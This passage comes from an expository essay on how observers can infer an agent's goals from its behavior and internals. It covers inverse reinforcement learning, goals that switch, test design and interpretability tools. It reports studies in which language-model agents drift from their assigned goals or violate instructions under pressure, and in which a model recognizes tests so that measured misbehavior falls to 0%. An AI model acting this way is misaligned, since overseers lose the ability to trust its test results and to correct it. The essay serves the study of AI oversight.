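The numbers $\theta$ define the policy, $\eta_t$ is the step size, and $J$ is the expected total reward. The weights $\omega$ measure how much the learner values each known feature, such as the color of a square. The observer looks for the weights that best predict the changes in $\theta$. Ramponi and colleagues prove a limit on her error that has two parts. The first shrinks as she watches more steps of learning, but the second shrinks only as she sees more behavior at each step. In their experiments, the second part seemed to have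 little effect.

Their method recovered the rewards of four kinds of learner in a grid world, including some that didn't follow the rule it assumed. The earlier method failed on one of the four and needed more steps on two others. Their method also found a good reward for the hopper.

The observer has to assume that the step sizes $\eta_t$ are positive. If she allowed negative ones, she could reverse the signs of both $\eta_t$ and $\omega$ without changing any prediction. She then couldn't tell a mouse that likes the corner and is learning to reach it from one that dislikes the corner and is learning to reach it anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann found this same ambiguity between a planner and its negation. Watching an agent learn does not remove it, so observers still have to assume that agents learn to get what they want.

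To use either method, the observer must know the policy at several moments, but a learner's policy may change after every attempt. Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, group consecutive attempts into bundles and treat each bundle as if a single policy had produced it. A larger bundle gives the observer more data about that policy but mixes together behavior from more stages of learning, so an intermediate size works best. They allow any reward function, not just a weighted sum of features, but assume that the learning rate is small and known to the observer.

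They tested this on a seven-by-seven grid, using 5,000 attempts in 333 bundles of 15. A new agent trained on the inferred reward scored 57.8, about the same as the 57.5 of an agent trained on the true one. The rough shape of the reward was visible after the first 750 attempts. The result depended partly on the observer guessing the structure of the learner's neural network. When the observer used a network with twice as many hidden units, the score fell to 46.9.

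### What a learner's mistakes reveal

An expert driver stays on the track, so an observer learns little about how much she would mind hitting a wall or skidding on gravel. Ramponi and colleagues point out that a driver who is still learning the circuit gets into such situations, and an observer can tell from her reactions which ones she wants to avoid. Sivakumar and colleagues likewise found that their estimates of the reward in their grid varied least in the squares the learner had visited most often.

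How much these mistakes reveal depends on how the learner makes them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) first considers a "no-regret" learner, whose average shortfall from the best fixed choice goes to zero. An observer of such a learner can generally identify only its favorite option. For example, a learner that chooses the best option from the start and never tries another is no-regret, and it behaves the same whether the other options are worthless or just as good. The observer can identify the favorite by assuming that the learner wants whatever it chose last, a crude rule that in total loses at most one unit of reward more than the learner does.

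Another case is a learner whose choices follow the softmax and whose estimates of the rewards gradually become correct. Its mistakes are informative because it makes a mistake less often when the mistake loses more reward. If the observer knows how closely the learner's choices track its estimates, she can infer the rewards from how often it chooses each option, and her average error goes to zero. The bound on her error is weaker when the learner rarely chooses one of the options. An observer who wants to predict how the mouse would behave in a different maze needs to know the rewards of all the branches, since its favorite may not exist there.

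### A goal that can switch

Now suppose that the mouse is as competent as Ann and Bob think, but that its goal may change. Between any two forks, it switches from one goal to the other with probability $h$. Let $q_n$ be an observer's probability that the mouse wanted the corner at fork $n$, after seeing which way it turned. Her probability that it will want the corner at the next fork is

$$p_{n+1} = (1-h)\,q_n + h\,(1-q_n)$$

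The first term covers a mouse that wanted the corner and still does, and the second covers one that has just switched to it. Since $q_n$ cannot exceed 1, $p_{n+1}$ cannot exceed $1-h$, and the odds for either goal at the next fork can never exceed

$$\frac{1-h}{h}$$

This is 99 to 1 if $h$ is 0.01 and about a million to 1 if $h$ is one in a million. It holds for a record of any length and would hold even if each turn revealed the mouse's goal perfectly.

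The table shows Ann's and Bob's odds about the goal at the next fork if every turn is toward the corner. In the columns for a switching goal, $h$ is 0.01.

| Corner turns seen | Ann, fixed goal | Ann, switching goal | Bob, fixed goal | Bob, switching goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 to 1 for the cheese | 1,024 to 1 for the cheese | 1,024 to 1 for the corner | 1,024 to 1 for the corner |
| 1 | 114 to 1 for the cheese | 53 to 1 for the cheese | 9,216 to 1 for the corner | 98 to 1 for the corner |
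| 4 | 6 to 1 for the corner | 13 to 1 for the corner | 6.7 million to 1 for the corner | 88 to 1 for the corner |
| 7 | 4,670 to 1 for the corner | 87 to 1 for the corner | 4.9 billion to 1 for the corner | 88 to 1 for the corner |

Ann changes her mind sooner when the goal can switch, because she can still believe that the mouse once wanted the cheese. Bob becomes less confident, even though every turn supports him. With a fixed goal, their log odds always stayed 20 bits apart. With a goal that can switch, the gap shrinks to about a hundredth of a bit after seven turns, because their priors lose influence over time, as old evidence does.

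Their views can converge even when they see no evidence. Suppose the cheese never leaves the corner, so the odds would not change if the goal were fixed. If the goal can switch between mazes, each maze reduces the difference between Ann's and Bob's probabilities by the factor $1-2h$. After 100 mazes at $h = 0.01$, Ann gives the cheese a probability of 57% and Bob gives it 43%. They are approaching agreement only because both are becoming less certain of what the mouse wants now. They still disagree as much as ever about what it wanted in the first maze.

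### Disagreement about the switching rate

The prior over the starting goal now matters little, but the observers also need a prior over $h$. Suppose Ann and Bob both know that the file-clearing agent has the intended goal today. Ann thinks it has a one-in-a-million chance of acquiring the harmful goal at each task, and Bob thinks the chance is one in a billion. Ann therefore puts the probability of a switch within the next million tasks at 63%, while Bob puts it at 0.1%.

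A record without switches does little to settle the disagreement about $h$, just as a clean record did little to rule out an agent that rarely gets the chance to delete anything important. If the observers noticed a single switch, it would multiply the odds on Ann's rate by 1,000. They will therefore keep disagreeing until they see the goal switch or have watched for a very long time without seeing a switch.

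An observer who has no idea how often the agent's goal changes can assume that changes become less likely as the record grows. Orseau and colleagues use a prior in which the chance of a switch at step $t$ is $1/(t+1)$. The odds that the current goal lasts through the next step can then reach $t$ to 1. After a long record, an observer who is sure of the current goal gives it about even odds of lasting as long again, much as someone might for a program if they knew only how long it had run without failing.

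### A journey with a change of mind

Orseau and colleagues applied this prior to one journey in their grid of balloons. The triangle heads toward one balloon, turns away before reaching it, and goes to the green one. They scored three accounts of the journey by how surprising the journey was under each.

| Account | Surprise, in nats |
|---|---|
| A device that reacts to what is in front of it | 64.5 |
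| An agent that may switch goals | 30.3 |
| An agent with one fixed goal | 92.1 |

An observer who started undecided and considered only fixed goals would favor a device over an agent by about a trillion to 1. If she allowed the goal to switch, she would favor an agent by about 700 trillion to 1. Allowing the switch shifts the odds by 89 bits, far more than the 10 bits that separate a skeptic with prior odds of 1,000 to 1 from someone undecided. An observer who considers only fixed goals may therefore become very confident that an agent whose goal changed has no goal.

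Switching goals has to carry a penalty, or an agent that changed its goal at every step could explain any behavior. Under this prior, a switch at step 20 adds a penalty of about 4.4 nats but avoids the 62-nat penalty that the detour carries for an agent with a fixed goal. A random walk would need so many switches that the penalties would add up quickly, which is why Orseau and colleagues say that a system still counts as an agent only if it rarely switches goals.

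### Animals with changing goals

Researchers who study real mice use similar models. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) discusses an earlier proposal that an animal's goals change with fatigue, satiation and curiosity. That proposal models the animal's reward as a weighted combination of a few maps of how attractive each place is, with weights that change smoothly over time. The 2023 paper instead lets the animal switch between separate reward functions. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) also recovers rewards that vary over time, and applies its method to mice in a maze and mice moving freely.

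A reward function that can change at every moment fits even more behavior than a fixed one, so these models need further assumptions. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for the explanation with the fewest switches, or for rewards that share a small set of features. Like a simplicity prior, these assumptions narrow the choice, but they are not evidence that the animal's goals rarely change.

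### Goal drift in language-model agents

In tests of language models, researchers usually know which goal the agent was given, and they measure how far its behavior departs from that goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models from 2024 manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions told each model either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News articles and emails then pushed it toward the other goal without directly telling it to switch. The drift score is the drop in the share of its budget that the model put into stocks that suited its assigned goal, relative to a run without pressure, so a fall from 80% to 60% scores 0.2.

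When the goal was stated briefly, models told to maximize profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and models told to minimize emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Firmer instructions reduced drift considerably. In a harder test, the models had to first pursue profits as a means to reducing emissions, then return to the original goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. The models were generally worse at selling stocks they no longer needed than at choosing new ones.

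Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by altering the record of the first phase. Replacing it with equally long filler produced little drift. Replacing the model's own replies with random text produced more drift, as if the model were copying the pattern of its earlier replies. They consider this evidence only suggestive. If the model was copying, some of this drift is closer to a habit than to a new goal.

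Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, most from 2025. Apart from GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison, the models showed almost no drift in 30 steps under pressure. By the rule of three, ten such runs only show that a model's switching rate is below about 1% per step, and only in that setting. When the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued to drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. In a simulated emergency room, where the models put a queue of patients in order, most recovered much better. A single value of $h$ would describe these models badly, because their chance of switching depends on what is already in the record.

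Part of the measured drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini often fell short until the instructions explicitly required the whole budget, including stocks it already held, to serve the goal, after which it complied consistently. In another test, Menon and colleagues rewrote the original instructions halfway through, changing the goal from profits to emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximizing profits. This is drift relative to the new instructions, but an observer who saw only the trades would infer an unchanged goal.

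### Drift, learning or one complicated goal

A single fixed goal that mentions time can describe any sequence of changing goals. "The mouse wanted the cheese until fork 40 and then wanted the corner" and "the mouse always wanted the cheese before fork 40 and the corner after it" can assign the same probability to every turn. Preferring the simpler description hardly helps an observer choose between them either, since both have to specify fork 40.

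The two explanations can make different predictions if the mouse plans ahead. A mouse whose fixed goal includes the change has reason to prepare for it, for instance by staying near the corner as fork 40 approaches. A mouse whose goal drifts has no such reason unless it foresees the drift and cares what its later self will want.

Repeated changes provide more evidence about whether an agent's goals are drifting or fixed. If a mouse switches between food and water ten times, and describing the time of each switch takes 10 bits, an account based on drift needs 100 bits for the timing. If the mouse always seeks water when it is thirsty, describing that rule might take 30 bits, however many times the mouse switches. An observer who can tell when the mouse is thirsty should then prefer the fixed goal of satisfying both needs. The changing weights in the models of animal behavior may partly reflect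 fixed goals of this kind.

Learning usually looks different from both. A learner's early acts tend to be inefficient for any simple goal, and its later ones move steadily toward one of them. A mouse that runs efficiently to the cheese for a week and then just as efficiently to the corner doesn't seem to be learning how to run mazes. But it may have learned that the corner leads to a larger store of cheese, in which case its beliefs have changed and its goal has not.

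All three explanations are possible for the coding agents tested in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026). Each agent completed 12 programming tasks under an instruction that favored one value over another, such as efficiency over security, while comments in the code argued for the other value. When the instruction favored efficiency over security, GPT-5 mini followed it at first but was violating it in every run by the ninth task. The model showed no such trend when the instruction favored security over efficiency.

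Random goal drift should have moved the agent about as readily in either direction. The asymmetry suggests that GPT-5 mini ranked security above efficiency all along and that the comments gave it more and more reason to act on that ranking. It might also have been learning what its employer wanted, since some of the comments claimed to come from auditors or the legal department, but that alone wouldn't explain why it gave less weight to comments on the other side. In some runs without pressure, violations increased when the instruction favored convenience, but a second model that looked for deliberate violations didn't find any, so Saebo and colleagues suspect that the agent simply failed to follow the instruction.

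*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two failures that a single drift score combines. In "commitment drift", the agent loses the intention, while in "binding drift" it keeps the intention but loses track of which object the intention concerns. An agent told to protect one file might stop protecting files in the first case and protect the wrong file in the second.

An observer should treat the early tasks as out of date if the agent's goal drifted. If the agent instead has a fixed ranking of values, those tasks still show how it will act whenever the same conditions return. In another of Saebo and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 mini had instructions to keep user records in full instead of anonymizing them. It never violated the instructions when the code contained no comments about privacy, and almost always did when such comments had built up.

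## What observers gain by choosing tests and looking inside the agent

So far Ann and Bob have mostly waited for the mouse to meet a fork. If they can build the mazes themselves, they can always put the cheese away from the corner, so that every maze contains a fork instead of one in a thousand. Ann then needs about seven mazes instead of 7,000. Building the mazes also lets them tell the two goals apart even if the cheese would otherwise always be in the corner. This is the strongest reply to those who think behavior cannot settle an agent's goals.

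### Measuring a reward by halving

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) worked out how much an observer can learn by choosing the tasks. They assume that a person has the same private reward function in every task, that each task adds a known reward, and that the person acts optimally for the sum of the two. For example, a driver who is parking gets the task's reward for getting into the space, while the private reward covers courtesy to pedestrians and other drivers.

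Two private reward functions lead to the same optimal behavior in every such task if and only if they differ by a constant. Amin and Singh's earlier result also left the units of reward undetermined. Here the known reward fixes the units, because the observer can see how much of it the agent will give up in exchange for private reward.

The procedure is a binary search. In each place the mouse can either stay forever or leave for an empty room whose reward is zero, and the observer adds a known bonus or penalty for staying. If the mouse stays, its private reward for the place plus the bonus or penalty must be at least zero. If it leaves, the total must be at most zero. Suppose the mouse's reward for the corner is 0.6, and the observer knows only that it lies between −1 and 1. The mouse stays when there is no bonus or penalty, stays when the penalty is 0.5 and leaves when the penalty is 0.75,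 so the observer learns that the reward lies between 0.5 and 0.75. Seven tasks are enough to find the reward to within 0.01, and 20 are enough to find it to within one part in a million. The number of tasks needed doesn't depend on the number of places, because each demonstration shows what the mouse would do from all of them.

This calculation doesn't use the observers' priors. Ann and Bob only need to agree on a range that contains the true reward to reach the same estimate, whatever their reference languages.

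The calculation assumes that the agent never makes a mistake. If the mouse chose wrongly one time in ten, all seven answers would be right in only 48% of searches, and one early error would leave the search in the wrong half for good. Repeating each task five times and taking the majority answer raises this to 94%, but takes 35 tasks instead of seven. A softmax mouse would be harder to measure, because it errs most when two options are nearly equal in value, and the search is designed to present such options. Arghal and colleagues doubt that language-model agents meet the assumptions behind such experiments, including optimal behavior, observation of everything relevant, and perfect generalization to new environments.

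### When someone else sets the tasks

Amin and colleagues also studied a learner that acts on the person's behalf in tasks it doesn't choose, even when an adversary chooses them. The person steps in to demonstrate the right behavior only when the learner's policy loses more than some tolerance $\epsilon$.

The learner keeps track of an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that contains the true reward function. It acts as if the reward function at the center were correct. Each correction rules out everything on one side of the center, and the learner draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left. With $d$ unknown rewards, this shrinks the volume by a factor of at least $e^{1/(2(d+1))}$. Reward functions very close to the true one always survive, so the volume cannot shrink forever. The total number of mistakes $M$ therefore satisfies

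$$M \le 2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\epsilon}$$

For $d = 10$ unknown rewards and a tolerance of $\epsilon = 0.01$, the limit is about 1,570 mistakes. In the worst case, any method makes at least a number of mistakes proportional to $d \log(1/\epsilon)$, because the adversary can keep asking about whichever reward the learner knows least well.

This result limits the number of mistakes, but the learner may still not know the reward. If every task is the same, it can copy the first demonstration, never make another mistake and learn nothing more. The learner is certain to know the reward to within $\epsilon$ only when no possible task could lead it to make another mistake. The bound also doesn't determine when the mistakes will happen or how much harm they will do. A learner could complete a million tasks without a correction and then make one of its remaining mistakes while handling a company's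 customer records.

An observer may have only partial control, for example if she can add bonuses to a maze but can't rebuild it. If every route takes the mouse through the same door equally often, no bonus will reveal how much it likes the door. Amin and colleagues prove that the observer can identify the reward in a fixed environment if the available policies differ enough in how much time they spend in each place. Their guarantee weakens as the policies become more similar in this respect.

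### Two environments instead of many

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found that two environments are often enough under a different assumption, that the agent maximizes its reward plus a bonus for randomness (entropy regularization). Such an agent's choices follow the softmax. An observer who knows the size of the bonus can therefore learn from the choice frequencies how much the agent prefers one option to another, whereas an optimal agent's choices show only which option it prefers.

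Because of potential shaping, one environment still doesn't determine the reward. With $n$ states and $k$ actions in each, there are $nk$ unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent probabilities. The $n$ missing numbers are the values of the states, meaning the reward the agent expects from each state onward.

Now suppose the observer also sees the policy in a second environment, with the same rewards for each act in each state but a different discount factor or different transitions. Cao and colleagues prove that the two policies together determine the reward up to a constant if the pair of environments is "value-distinguishing". This requires that the equation

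$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde P(s' \mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s')$$

can hold for all states and acts only when $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant. The tildes mark the second environment. The condition means that no change to the rewards, apart from adding a constant, counts as potential shaping in both environments.

The box with two levers fails this condition, even though rewiring its doors separated a mouse that likes lever A from one that hates it and likes room X. Rewiring cannot reveal whether the mouse likes the box itself. A reward of 5 for pulling either lever would not change the mouse's choice under either wiring, because the mouse always leaves after one pull and never comes back. To measure that reward, the observer would have to let the mouse stay in the box or return to it.

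Cao and colleagues also note that the answer may be unstable when the equations barely distinguish the possibilities. Suppose the mouse gets a reward of 1 for pulling lever A, and the rival hypothesis is that it gets 0.1 for the pull and 0.1 for every step it then spends in room X. At a discount factor of 0.9, both hypotheses predict that it pulls lever A 73% of the time. At 0.5, the first still predicts 73% but the rival predicts 55%, and about 100 pulls provide 10 bits of evidence. At 0.91, the rival predicts 75%, and it takes about 5,800 pulls to get the same evidence.

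An observer can't adjust an agent's patience directly, but she can get the same effect by changing the chance that the session ends after each step, as long as the agent knows about the change. If the session has a fixed deadline, she may not need a second environment. She can determine the reward up to a constant from how the agent's choices change as the deadline approaches. This requires that the rewards stay the same over time, that she knows what the agent receives at the end, that the agent can reach every state, and that its possible paths are varied enough.

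None of these experiments can distinguish a planner and its rewards from their negations.

### Searching for the mazes that matter

An observer who can choose her tests must still find the situations that distinguish the goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a similar search in training, where the aim is to give an agent the right goal. In their maze, the cheese is usually in the corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for the intended goal of reaching the cheese.

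Their first theorem gives a condition under which the proxy can survive training. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and a share $\alpha$ of the training mazes distinguish the two goals, a mouse that always heads for the corner has an average score at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. Training that stops within $\epsilon$ of the best possible average can therefore leave the proxy in place whenever $\alpha \le \epsilon$.

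The alternative is to train on the mazes where the mouse's regret, its shortfall from the best possible score, is largest. An adversary chooses these mazes, and the goal of training is to make the maximum regret small. A mouse that sees the whole maze could in principle act optimally in every maze, so the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. If training brings the maximum regret within $\epsilon$ of zero, the mouse's average regret is at most $\epsilon$ under any later mix of mazes, even one in which the cheese is never in the corner.

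Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared standard training with several regret-based methods, varying the share of distinguishing mazes from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. One method stores and reuses the mazes with the highest estimated regret, and another also makes small random changes to the stored mazes. When the cheese usually lay in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded with 1% distinguishing mazes, about a tenth of what standard training needed, and some succeeded with less. The strongest combination, which edited mazes and calculated the best possible score exactly, was robust at every share above zero in all three environments.

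The weaker methods failed when distinguishing mazes became too rare. A method that only reuses mazes cannot use one it has never encountered. If the share of distinguishing mazes is zero, editing helps only if it can turn an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one. Poor estimates of regret caused another failure. In an environment with keys and chests, one method used the agent's best score so far in a maze as the best possible score. The agent rarely scored well by chance when there were few chests, so the method underestimated the agent's regret and did worse than standard training.

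These results concern which goal training instills. The trainer knows the intended goal and can reward the mouse for pursuing it, whereas Ann and Bob are trying to find out what an already trained mouse wants. They can still use the same search, which looks for mazes in which the mouse misses cheese it could have reached. An observer who thinks the mouse wants cheese can look for such mazes and then ask what other goal would explain the mouse's behavior in them. This helps when nobody has thought of the rival goal, here the corner, beforehand. If the search finds nothing, the mouse may want cheese, or the search may be unable to produce the maze that would show otherwise.

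### Tests that nobody runs

The company could test its file-clearing agent by deliberately setting the wrong permissions on the real records. An agent with the harmful goal would then delete the records. Ann gives that goal a probability of 1%, so her expected loss from the test is $10 million, compared with $6.3 million from running the agent for a million ordinary tasks. Bob's expected losses are $100,000 and $63,000. Neither would choose this test, although it would settle their disagreement at once.

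*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter, gives an extreme example of a belief that persists because its holder never tests it. The holder is AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, which maximizes expected reward under a simplicity prior over all computable environments. Leike and Hutter choose a reference language that gives great weight to one environment. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows a certain routine, but any departure leads to "hell", where the reward is zero forever. While the agent keeps to the routine, this environment makes the same predictions as the agent's other hypotheses combined, so every likelihood ratio is 1 and the agent's belief in hell never changes.

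Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the prior odds for this environment are $1/\epsilon$ to 1. Leaving the routine is then worth at most $\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$, so the agent stays as long as it expects more than $\epsilon$ from staying. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, it would keep to a routine worth 2% of the maximum reward. An agent rewarded for predicting a sequence could stick to a method that is right a third of the time, even though tossing a coin would be right half the time.

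Odds of 100 to 1 are only 6.6 bits, less than the 10-bit prior Ann overcame with about seven forks. But this bias lasts forever because the agent never takes the step that would provide evidence. Similarly, an observer who is 99% sure that a test would end in disaster never runs it, so she gets no evidence from it, though she may be right about the danger. If Bob is less worried and runs the test, Ann can learn from the result, but she also shares the risk.

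Forcing the agent to explore removes the bias. Leike and Hutter object that the known way of doing this requires too much exploration, including acts that the agent itself expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

An easier test to run would use fake records on an isolated server. If Ann thinks a harmful agent would be fooled nine times in ten, one pass cuts her odds that the agent has the harmful goal to a tenth of what they were, as much as 2.3 million clean tasks would. If Bob thinks the agent would always recognize the fake, he learns nothing from a pass.

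*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that supports Bob's caution. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior unexpectedly fell to 0%. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to the model's improved ability to recognize tests. Anthropic's researchers then subtracted a pattern of internal activity associated with recognizing a test, and the rate rose to about 8%. The 0% rate was therefore weak evidence that the model would behave well outside tests. The 8% rate needs interpreting too, because it comes from an altered model, and the alteration may have affected more than the recognition of tests.

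### Evidence from inside the agent

Observers can also examine an agent's internal activity. A reading of that activity multiplies the odds between two goals by its likelihood ratio, just as an act does. An observer can calculate this ratio only if she knows how often her instrument would give that reading for an agent with each goal.

Suppose a tool for reading the mouse's brain reports "corner" every time Ann uses it. She allows a 5% chance that the tool is responding to something else, such as the shape of the maze, and would report "corner" whatever the mouse wanted. All the reports together can multiply her odds on the corner by at most 1/0.05, or 20, so she still favors the cheese by about 51 to 1. Two turns toward the corner would multiply those odds by 81. The turns can provide more evidence because the mouse's mistakes at different forks are independent, while repeated readings share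 any fault in the tool.

Arghal and colleagues chose tests for GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model that had to reach a goal square in a grid, and also looked inside the model. In one test they added a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves went toward it. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. An observer who watched only grids without keys would have missed this attraction to keys. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

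They also trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been optimal on the reconstructed one. An inaccurate internal picture of the grid might therefore explain many failures that would otherwise count as evidence against the model having the goal. Overall, though, more of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid (87%) than on the reconstruction (82.5%). In an open grid, two of the four possible moves often lead toward the goal, so some mistakes would look optimal by chance even on an unrelated map. The researchers could change the model's choices only by altering its internal activity in every layer at once, so it is unclear how much the model relies on the information the probe found.

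Other tools translate internal activity into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a pattern of activity and another to reconstruct the pattern from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstructions but does not explicitly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings by independent methods. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes recognized a test without mentioning it.

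They also tried the method on a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. Automated auditors using this method outperformed those using others, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. An observer can estimate a method's likelihood ratios from experiments like this one, where the answer is known. The estimates apply to an unfamiliar agent only if a hidden goal that arises by accident looks similar inside the network to one that researchers planted.

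Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic now considers tools for looking inside models more urgent. Observers have relied on the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic already uses monitors based on translating internal activity into text. Lindsey's team does not yet trust these tools as the main safeguard, and it has found a complete account of a model's mechanisms hard to obtain. Given these limits, a result from such a tool can justify further investigation, but it can't by itself overcome a large disagreement between observers' priors.

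### Two readings of the same network

Ann and Bob could examine the same network and disagree about what they found, partly because they have to choose the units in which to describe it. Many researchers think that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, so an observer must first train a second model to separate them. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues as a working hypothesis that the field misread the evidence for this and that most neurons are understandable as they are. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, lend this hypothesis some support. Individual neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in altered models, although they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

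This choice is like choosing a reference language. A goal that takes one unit to describe in Ann's scheme may take a combination of many in Bob's, so they may disagree about which account of the network is simpler.

Observers' findings also depend on which tool they use to look inside the agent and when they use it. In the study by Arghal and colleagues, a probe that could combine signals in complex ways identified 76% of the squares in a medium-sized grid, while a simpler one identified 39%. The better probe recovered about 75% of the grid before the model reasoned about its move but only 60% afterward, while the model's next move became easier to read. One observer might conclude that the model plans with a map and another that it merely selects the next step. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a tool for reading concepts from a model's intermediate layers by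 discarding noisy data and filtering out spurious words. The original and improved versions can give different readings of the same activity.

Connections inside a network can mislead observers too. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that a strong connection can join two components that are never active together on ordinary data. Such a connection may be an accident of how the network stores information, even though it appears to have a function. But an observer looking for a hidden goal can't dismiss it just because it goes unused in ordinary situations, since a mechanism that operates only at a decisive moment would also look inactive until then.

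Even if Ann and Bob agree that part of the mouse's brain represents the corner, they still need an assumption about how the mouse uses that representation. The mouse might be seeking the corner, avoiding it or just keeping track of where it is. They can test some of these readings by using them to predict what the mouse will do in a new maze and then building it. When they can't run a test, such as giving the file-clearing agent access to the real records, they have to judge each tool by how well it has predicted behavior in other situations.
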